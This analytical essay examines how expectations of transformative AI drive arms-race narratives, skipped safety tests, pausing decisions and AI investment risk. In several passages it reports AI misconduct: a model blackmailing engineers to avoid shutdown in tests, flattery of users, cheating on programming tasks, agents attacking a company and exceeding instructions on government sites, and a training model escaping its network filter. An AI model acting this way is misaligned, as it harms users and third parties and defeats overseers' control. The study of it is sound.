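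The model's results depend heavily on its assumption that one reckless project is as dangerous as two. If a second one added more than 2 to the cost in the $c=3$ game, going slowly would be the best choice even against a rival who was racing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the strategies, and they stress that cooperation requires a way to verify what the other side is doing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage to the possible moves and finds that in a single round each side sabotages the other, although cooperation would give the highest growth. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend). In both models, fear of a rival pushes countries to race, but they may hold back if they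 also fear the technology.

### Whether China was racing

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican telling a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". Officials seem to have believed this in private too. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior team came back to China.

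Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it is far from clear that the United States and China are racing. They don't see the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they note that China's leaders, at least in public, don't obviously talk or act as if they mean to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who calls the story of a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

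*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines the role of technology companies in spreading the story. Yi-Ling Liu, one of the co-authors, draws on it in the Transformer article. She reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, focuses on putting AI to use across industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China did announce in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, but a country can pursue that goal without trying to build AGI. More tellingly, the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a large state-led AGI project would require.

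According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials in 2017 for billions of dollars in public funding, saying the company needed it to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The claim about China looks like a pretext, though Altman may have believed it.

People who think the race is real have several good replies. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Public plans are weak evidence about secret programmes, since the original Manhattan Project didn't appear in any public plan. Liu notes that Zhipu raised only about $2 billion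 while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, but Chinese companies have less capital and fewer advanced chips, so they may be spending what they can afford.

The best-known argument for racing relies on a prediction about China, not on what China is doing now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. He wanted the United States to build a lead large enough that it could later slow down to make its systems safe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China won't launch a preventive war in the meantime and that Washington will use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration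 would do so.

The public evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the Chinese state was racing to superintelligence in 2024. The same evidence is much weaker against a future race, and by the arithmetic above, a government might accelerate on a one-in-three chance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes an earlier paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

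It is harder to show that American talk has pushed China towards racing. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2025), American limits on chip sales are at least as likely to have encouraged innovation in China as to have held it back. Both reports fit a self-fulfilling prophecy, but neither shows that Beijing has decided to race because Washington said China was already racing.

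### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In one Cold War case, the true numbers eventually came out. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik on a rocket of the same type. That December, US intelligence expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use by mid-1959. In 1958 it estimated that they could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

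American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had four. The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build, but many Americans took them as a forecast of what it would build.

Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes soon after taking office. The United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines. Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

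The false estimate was only part of the cause of what looks like a prophecy that fulfilled itself a decade late. Polaris and Minuteman were under way before Kennedy's election. McNamara told reporters as early as February 1961 that there was no gap, and the administration settled on the final size of the Minuteman force after the estimates had collapsed. The Air Force wanted far more missiles than it got, and Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defence. The Soviet Union would surely have built more ICBMs once it had a better design than its first, which was slow and awkward to launch. The belief in a gap probably made the arms race larger and faster, but the two countries would have had an arms race without it.

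Satellites ended the mistake about Soviet missiles after about four years, but they can't photograph China's intentions.

### Companies founded out of fear of AI

Some of the people who warned that AI could be catastrophic helped create the companies that now build it. Shane Legg was already worried about the dangers of superintelligence when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. DeepMind's founders approached their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who feared an AI catastrophe, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round.

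In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Fisher and Severini say hugely influenced elite opinion on the risk that AI might destroy humanity. Elon Musk recommended it publicly that summer. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December. Altman reasoned like a country in the RAND game that is sure its rival will accelerate. According to Transformer, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace of progress later left to found Anthropic.

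Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing a critic. His 2015 email is better evidence because he wrote it privately, before OpenAI existed.

The claim that warnings influenced these founders is therefore fairly strong, but it is less clear that they acted out of fear. A machine powerful enough to end humanity could also be the most valuable invention in history, and some readers of a book about such a machine may have been more excited by its value than by its danger.

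The claim that nobody would have built such systems without the warnings is even weaker. Google had a large AI research group of its own, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Worried donors also gave little by later standards. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Microsoft has since invested more than 400 times as much. But early money can matter more than its size suggests. In 2010, very few investors would fund a company that said it wanted to build AGI.

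The warnings plausibly brought powerful AI forward by some years, and they certainly affected who leads the field. Whether that did harm depends on what those leaders have done that others would not have. Anthropic's founders would say that a laboratory run by worried people does safety research that others would neglect, while their critics would say that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Both are probably right, but nobody can tell which effect is larger, because we can't observe a world without Anthropic.

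### Stories about dangerous AI in training data

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet. Some of that text describes AI systems that lie, seek power or kill people. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, the researcher Alex Turner warned that a model trained on such text may become more likely to adopt bad goals.

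In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test, comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered with a list of banned terms to remove most text about AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

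The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new model loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The added documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team used the rest to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

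| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions the documents covered | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a very large effect, but the bad ones had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so 45% and 51% both suggest little preference either way. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter took out far more than warnings. It flagged over 9% of the pretraining data, including ordinary discussion of AI and science fiction.

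Developers also put a model through post-training, which teaches it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. After it, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing plenty of bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. However, some models that received the bad examples only late in training remained more misaligned afterwards.

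These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the team could afford only one training run of each kind. It also didn't use the reinforcement learning that large companies now rely on. The models were tested by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting on a computer for hours.

Anthropic has found similar signs in much larger models. In up to 96% of trials using fictional scenarios, its Claude Opus 4 model blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that post-training had failed to cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. In one experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's intended values cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This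 shows that training text can improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, since good examples might help whatever the cause was. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

The AI Futures Project explains why it isn't very worried in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It expects post-training to use a growing share of computing power and so to have more influence on a model's values, though it admits that it has no formal argument linking the two. The group has an interest in this conclusion because it wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about misaligned AI from which Tice's team drew some of its test questions.

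Even if the effect turns out to be large, people wouldn't have to stop publishing warnings, because developers could instead add examples of AI behaving well to the training data. Tice's team got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining. Adding them lowered the models' average score on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

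## Urgency as a reason to skip safeguards

In the RAND race game, a country accelerates by taking resources away from reducing risks. Inside a company or an army, the same choice usually comes up on a smaller scale, such as whether to finish testing a system before releasing it. Skipping the test is sometimes right, depending on how much harm testing would prevent and how much would be lost by waiting. People who expect transformative AI soon can easily overestimate that loss.

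### What a day of delay costs

Suppose that a test takes $D$ days and lowers the chance of a failure from $p_0$ to $p_1$. If the failure would do damage $L$ and each day of delay costs $c$, the test is worth running if

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > c\,D.$$

If a failure would cause a loss of 1,000 units, a 30-day test that cuts its chance from 5% to 1% prevents an expected loss of 40. Managers who think each day of delay loses 1 unit will run the test, because they expect to lose only 30 by waiting. If they think each day loses 2 units, they expect to lose 60 and skip the test. If the true loss was 1 unit a day, they have accepted an expected loss of 40 to avoid losing 30, which leaves them 10 units worse off on average. The decision changes at about 1.33 units a day, so even a modest overestimate can lead them to skip the test.

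Managers can also shorten a test. If the first five days catch the most obvious faults and cut the chance of failure to 3.8%, that reduction is worth 12.

| Choice | Net value if delay costs 1 a day | Net value if delay costs 2 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day test | 10 | −20 |
| Five-day test | 7 | 2 |
| No test | 0 | 0 |

At 2 a day, the short test is the best choice. Urgency may therefore shorten tests more often than it eliminates them, and outsiders will find a shortened test harder to notice than a skipped one.

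Expecting transformative AI can raise $c$. An ordinary firm that waits a month loses a month's sales. A firm that thinks the first superintelligence will be worth 100,000 to whoever builds it also worries about being beaten to it. If it believes each day of delay lowers its chance of winning by a thousandth of a percentage point, that adds an expected loss of 1 per day, enough to make it skip the 30-day test. Nobody can measure such a small effect in a race that has never happened.

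But the same expectation can be a reason to run the test, because a more powerful system may do more damage when it fails. If a failure would cause a loss of 2,000 instead of 1,000, the 30-day test is worth 80. That is more than the 60 lost to delay at 2 a day, so managers should run it.

Experience corrects this kind of mistake slowly, because a manager who skips the test on ten releases saves 300 days and has a 60% chance of seeing no failure. Some firms also skip tests for reasons unrelated to expectations about AI. If customers and bystanders would bear half the damage, the test is worth only 20 to the firm, which will skip it even if each day of delay costs only 1.

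### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for his department (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, wrote that "speed wins", and told his staff to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

If Hegseth only means that an army can't wait for perfect alignment, he is right, because no AI model behaves exactly as its users intend. But he also claims, without giving any numbers, that $cD$ is larger than $(p_0-p_1)L$ for every system. His strategy covers both chatbots for three million military and civilian staff and AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution". An agent that misidentifies a target may get people killed, whereas a chatbot that gets the travel rules wrong wastes someone's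 afternoon. The agent therefore deserves a longer test, even if a day of delay does the same harm in both cases.

Hegseth also tells staff to weigh risks against each other "as if we were at war". In a war, people may die because a useful tool arrives a day late, so $c$ is high. Staff who must always assume a wartime $c$ can't adjust their decisions when a delay would do little harm.

The memorandum sets a target of making the latest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. A 30-day test that began on release day would use up the whole period. The target could still be reasonable, because suppliers could give the department early access, testers could automate much of their work, and a new model may be more reliable than the one it replaces. But a supplier whose model needed two months of checks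 would be at a disadvantage.

A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes security authorisations, certification, and "test and evaluation". Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks" and was "blowing up these barriers". He has a point, since slow approval can leave soldiers with worse equipment. But if testing counts only as a risk, nobody is weighing the failures it prevents. The memorandum orders staff to measure speed, usage and effects on missions, but not errors or accidents.

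The board has no power over the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons programmes. However, the Pentagon wrote many of its other safeguards itself, including its directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for realistic testing and senior review. The public text of the memorandum doesn't exempt that directive from the board's power.

The push for speed continued through the spring. In May, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. In June President Trump signed a wider memorandum on AI and national security, telling agencies to adopt AI faster but also to make sure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", and telling Hegseth to update the autonomous weapons directive. Its wording is more cautious than Hegseth's, but it also cancels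 a memorandum by President Biden, which came with rules requiring agencies to assess and test high-impact AI before using it. The best evidence of harm from the January strategy would be a list of the requirements that the board has waived and the faults that appeared afterwards.

The strategy isn't a clear example of harm from expecting *transformative* AI. Its public text never mentions AGI or superintelligence, though its classified annexes may. Most of Hegseth's urgency concerns models that companies already sell. If an officer skips a test because her unit needs a translation tool this week, and the tool fails, expectations about future AI didn't cause the harm. They would have if she had skipped the test because she expected China to have a decisive AI weapon within two years. Expectations do play some part in Hegseth's reasoning, since he writes that AI will redefine warfare over the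 next decade and that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future".

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more broadly against citing a supposed arms race with China as a reason to discard formal limits on acceptable risk, as advocates of faster AI now do. American engineers and officials worked out those limits during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, while their country kept its edge. Engineers still judge military and other safety-critical systems against those precedents.

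### Shorter tests and weaker promises at AI companies

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until 2024, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if other companies do.

OpenAI's version of this clause, from April 2025, lets the company relax a safeguard only if it judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and remains more protective than the competitor. There is some logic to this, because a company prevents less harm by withholding a dangerous capability that another company already sells. But each company may cite the other to justify relaxing its own safeguards, and two careless developers may cause more accidents than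 one.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. Its leaders said a one-sided commitment made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. This is the clearest case of a company loosening a safety commitment because of competitors, since the company itself gave that reason. The weaker promise would cause harm only if the company did something the old one would have prevented, so the change isn't yet evidence of harm.

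Testing periods have also become shorter. Brundage writes that by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with an upcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

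Brundage accepts that better methods explain some of the change, but he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would fix a larger share of the known or easily discovered problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes cheated on programming tasks. These examples are suggestive but not conclusive, because Brundage doesn't count how many problems companies caught before release in either period, and newer models do more things that can go wrong.

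A longer test of GPT-4o might not have helped. OpenAI later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was off about the model, but it released the model anyway because its other measurements looked good. It began to withdraw the model within days. A company can reasonably take more risks with a chatbot it can withdraw that quickly than with a model whose files anyone can download and keep.

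Brundage cites RAND researchers' finding that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. The companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. If both estimates are right, the systems may exist before the companies can protect them from theft.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own published framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The model was OpenAI's first to reach its "high" risk category for cybersecurity, and was part of an effort to regain the lead in AI programming tools.

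That lead is worth a lot of money whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete hard to sell programming tools even if both expected AI to improve slowly, so belief in transformative AI doesn't explain every hurried release. The belief probably adds to the pressure, because executives who expect a lasting first-mover advantage have more to lose than this quarter's sales, but these cases don't show how much it adds.

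Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do nearly every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He concludes that companies need *stricter* safeguards, because models will soon be too capable for companies to argue credibly that they can't do much harm. In terms of the calculation above, he thinks AI progress raises $L$ at least as much as $c$. His position is a good reason not to equate expecting transformative AI soon with being careless about it.

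### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed down despite heavy competitive pressure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons: its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

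OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure computers. The company said the cost and the delay to its research were great. It also expanded a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. If the system raises its most serious alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

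The new controls didn't prevent the next failure. On 20 September a model in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It stopped that training run, and then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the wider decision to 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for only about six days. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions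 on federal websites over the summer.

Before September, a manager at OpenAI might have put the chance of such an escape at 1%. Afterwards everyone knew the filter had a hole, so $p_0$ was much higher. A pause could then be worthwhile even for someone who thought each day of delay was a serious loss.

These pauses are strong evidence that companies can be cautious during a race. They are weaker evidence that companies will be cautious *before* something goes wrong, although the evidence about Astra came from testing, and OpenAI acted on it before release. There were other reasons to stop. Condon notes that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so another escape might have hurt OpenAI more than losing a few weeks of research.

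Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, didn't follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and had pointed to a 186-page risk report. Anthropic may have been right, because a company with better safeguards has less reason to stop. But OpenAI paused even though it couldn't count on Anthropic to wait.

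### Hanford and the fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project shows how long the effects of a hurried decision can last. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible. American leaders feared that Germany would build it first, but the German army had lost interest by 1942 because it thought a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

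In 1943 the project's leaders chose Hanford, a dry plain beside the Columbia River in Washington State, as the place to make plutonium. Plants there dissolved irradiated uranium in acid to extract the plutonium, which left intensely radioactive liquid. Stainless steel would have resisted the acid, but it was scarce in wartime, so engineers neutralised the waste and stored it underground in single-walled tanks of ordinary steel, which they regarded as temporary. Neutralising the waste increased its volume and produced a thick sludge that is hard to remove. Workers let the less radioactive liquids soak into the ground.

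Hanford also released radioactive iodine into the air. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so letting the fuel cool for 30 more days would have eliminated over 90% of what was left. In 1945 the plants processed fuel after only weeks of cooling and released several hundred thousand curies, compared with about 20 in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A federally funded study later found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, so it is uncertain how much harm the iodine did.

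Hanford released nearly all of the iodine after the original reason for hurrying, the fear of a German bomb, had gone. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, and Hanford's first separation plant started up the next month. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the people running the project wanted to finish it.

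GAO's *Hanford Cleanup*, a May 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the current official estimate for cleaning up the site as $364 billion to $589 billion, with work continuing until 2086. About 55 million gallons of waste remain in 177 tanks. In three tank groups, one from the war years, officials assume that 12 of the 43 single-walled tanks are leaking. Workers began turning some of the less radioactive waste into glass only in 2025.

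Most of Hanford's waste dates from the Cold War rather than the wartime rush, because the site kept making plutonium until the late 1980s. Single-walled tanks began as an emergency measure, but Hanford's managers kept building them as normal practice until 1964, long after stainless steel had stopped being scarce.

In 1943, nobody in Washington could rule out that Germany would become the only country with atomic bombs and win the war. Given that risk, storing the waste badly for a few years was probably reasonable, but continuing to do so for twenty years was a mistake.

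### When delay does more harm

The best argument for speed is that delay can kill people too. In the example above, managers who think each day of delay does 1 unit of harm when it really does 2 will run the 30-day test and cause 20 more units of harm than if they had skipped it. The opposite mistake, skipping the test because they overestimate the harm of delay, adds 10.

Covid-19 vaccines are a real case in which a day's delay did great harm. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying when regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, three weeks after Pfizer applied. The US government had already saved months by paying companies to manufacture doses before their trials finished. It wasted money on vaccines that failed, but nobody had to skip the trials. Because the trials had measured how well the vaccine worked, people could estimate roughly how many more people would die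 for each week of review.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) makes a similar case for AI. The company considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" because AI already helps people find treatments and defend against cyberattacks, but it also calls for limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people.

Anyone arguing that the benefits of an earlier release justify skipping a test would need to know how many people the system would help per day and whether the test would delay that help. If a hospital needs six months to install a diagnostic system and train its doctors, a 30-day test can run during that time without delaying anyone. The institutional obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe therefore mean that many tests cause less delay than they appear to. The argument for speed is stronger for a model that finds security flaws,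 because defenders can use it the day it is released and attackers may soon have something similar.

Delay could also give a rival an advantage. An essay in Time lists several things that affect whether rushing makes sense, including how much safety improves with extra time, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. Governments could learn something about each of these by studying past cases in which one army adopted a technology a month before another, and by gathering intelligence on how quickly a rival copies new models.

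In September 2026, as Condon reports, President Trump said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". If the lead is that large, there is reason to think delay would do little harm, since a country a year ahead will still be 11 months ahead after a 30-day test. Urgency makes much more sense for a country that is only a week ahead or is behind.

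OpenAI's pauses are a rare chance to measure how much an AI company loses by delaying. If the company lost few customers and little ground to Anthropic, executives at other companies have probably been overestimating $c$. If the pauses led it to lose researchers or large contracts, people who argue for speed would have a measured value to use for $c$.

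## Investment that depends on expected AI profits

Debt makes delay more expensive. A company that borrowed to buy its computers owes the same payments whether they are training a model or sitting idle during a two-week safety pause. By late 2026, companies across the AI industry had borrowed heavily, because investors had lent against the profits they expected from AI in later years.

Expected profits raise the share prices of AI companies, which makes it easier for them to sell new shares and to borrow. They spend the money on chips, buildings and power, which raises their suppliers' profits and share prices. If investors lower their expectations, share prices fall, lenders charge more or stop lending, and construction slows. Shareholders and lenders lose money, and construction workers lose jobs. This can happen while AI keeps improving, since investors only have to conclude that the profits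 will be smaller, come later, or go to somebody else.

### A data centre that earns its money too late

Suppose a company borrows 100 at 8% to build a data centre and repays the loan in equal instalments over five years. Each year it pays

$$\frac{100 \times 0.08}{1-1.08^{-5}} \approx 25.$$

If the data centre brings in 30 a year after running costs, the company can pay its instalments and keep 5. The chips become obsolete five years after they arrive, even if nobody uses them, because by then newer chips do the same work far more cheaply.

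If customers start using the data centre two years later than expected, the chips earn 30 a year for only three years, or 90 in total, while the company still owes about 125.

| What happens | Revenue over five years | Payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue starts on time | 150 | 125 | +25 |
| Revenue starts one year late | 120 | 125 | −5 |
| Revenue starts two years late | 90 | 125 | −35 |
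| Revenue starts on time, but competition cuts it by 20% a year | 101 | 125 | −24 |

In the last case, AI arrives on schedule and customers use it heavily. But rivals have built data centres too, and most of the benefit goes to customers through lower prices.

Money that arrives later is worth less, so a careful company would discount it. At an 8% discount rate, the data centre gains about 20 if revenue starts on time and loses about 34 if it starts two years late. If those are the only two possibilities, building makes sense only if the chance of being on time is above 63%. A company that raises its estimate of that chance from 60% to 70% after seeing an impressive new model will therefore build.

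A hyperscaler, one of the few companies that build and run the largest cloud data centres, can pay the first two instalments from its other profits and wait. A company with no other income defaults in the first year. Its lender might then sell the data centre for 50 to a buyer who earns 90 from it over the next three years.

### What makes high prices a bubble

In theory, a share is worth the income that its owner can reasonably expect from it, with later income discounted:

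$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{E[D_t]}{(1+r)^t},$$

where $D_t$ is the payment to the owner in year $t$ and $r$ is the return that investors require. A bubble is a price well above this value, usually because buyers are too optimistic or expect to sell to somebody else for even more.

A crash doesn't prove that there was a bubble. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of being worth 300 and a 70% chance of being worth 20. It is worth 104 on average, so that is a fair price, even though a buyer who pays it will probably lose about four-fifths of their money. AI shares may be a bet of this kind. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so economists may still disagree about whether there was a bubble long after a crash.

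Expecting AI profits can cause harm even when investors have calculated the odds correctly, because the investment can still fail. If a data centre project stops, for example, a builder may lose his job.

### When high valuations create growth

Share prices also affect how much companies build, so a forecast of growth that raises share prices can help produce that growth. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026) uses this feedback to argue that AI valuations can be both justified and fragile.

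His model depends on Tobin's $q$, the market value of capital such as data centres divided by what it would cost to replace. When $q$ is high, a company can create value for its shareholders by building more. The capital stock $K$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot K}{K} = \psi \ln q - \delta,$$

where $\psi$ measures how strongly investment responds to prices and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With $\psi = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the capital stock stays constant when $q$ is about 1.13. It grows by 8.5% a year if $q$ is 1.4 and shrinks by 5% a year if $q$ is 1.

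AI makes two stable outcomes possible in this model. Normally, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are only so many workers to use the machines. AI can also do the workers' tasks, so for a while the return on extra capital stops falling. AI also moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. This extra saving lowers the return investors require. The economy can therefore settle with either little AI capital and a high required return, or a lot of AI capital and a low required return.

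Optimism can move the economy from the first state to the second. Investors expect a boom and bid up $q$, companies build, AI spreads, owners save more, and the required return falls until the larger capital stock can sustain itself. The optimists are right partly because they acted on their optimism. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. If investors lose confidence halfway, $q$ falls, companies stop replacing worn-out capital, and the economy returns to where it started. This can happen without bad news about AI, just as Merton's sound bank could fail without making bad loans.

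Caballero's June 2026 revision changes an important part of this story. In the first version, fully rational investors could carry the economy to the high-capital state. In the revision they can't, because no price at the start would be consistent with the returns that investors later receive. The boom now needs investors to overestimate their returns for a while. If returns keep disappointing them, the extra return $x$ that they expect fades according to

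$$x_t = \frac{x_0}{1+h_0t},$$

where $h_0$ is the speed at which they learn. If they start out expecting an extra 4% a year and $h_0$ is 0.5, they still expect 2% after two years and 1% after six.

In this version, prices must eventually fall in every case, but the outcome depends on how much companies have built by then. The numbers behind Caballero's graphs imply a low state with about 1.15 units of capital, a high state with about 1.51, and a tipping point near 1.28. The boom collapses if investors lose faith before the economy passes the tipping point, but after that a loss of faith lowers share prices while the capital remains.

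Caballero doesn't claim to have measured any of this. He called the first version "a possibility argument", and the later graphs are only illustrations. Under the first version, a government might try to keep investors confident, but under the second it should expect prices to fall and prepare for the losses.

### What the spending implies about managers' beliefs

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, then work out how much productivity growth would justify it.

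| Year | Capital spending, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 226 |
| 2025 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 |
| 2027 (Wachter and Wachter's estimate) | 1,090 |

They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year. Spending of $155 billion would then have been just enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. In their model, the amount of capital that companies want is proportional to productivity. If productivity in the AI sector jumps by a factor $g$, companies first expand their stock by that factor and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Setting the total equal to spending from 2024 to 2027 gives

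$$620\,(1.75g - 0.75) = 2{,}452, \qquad g \approx 2.7.$$

So for these investments to break even, AI capital has to support productivity about 2.7 times as high as before the boom.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance.

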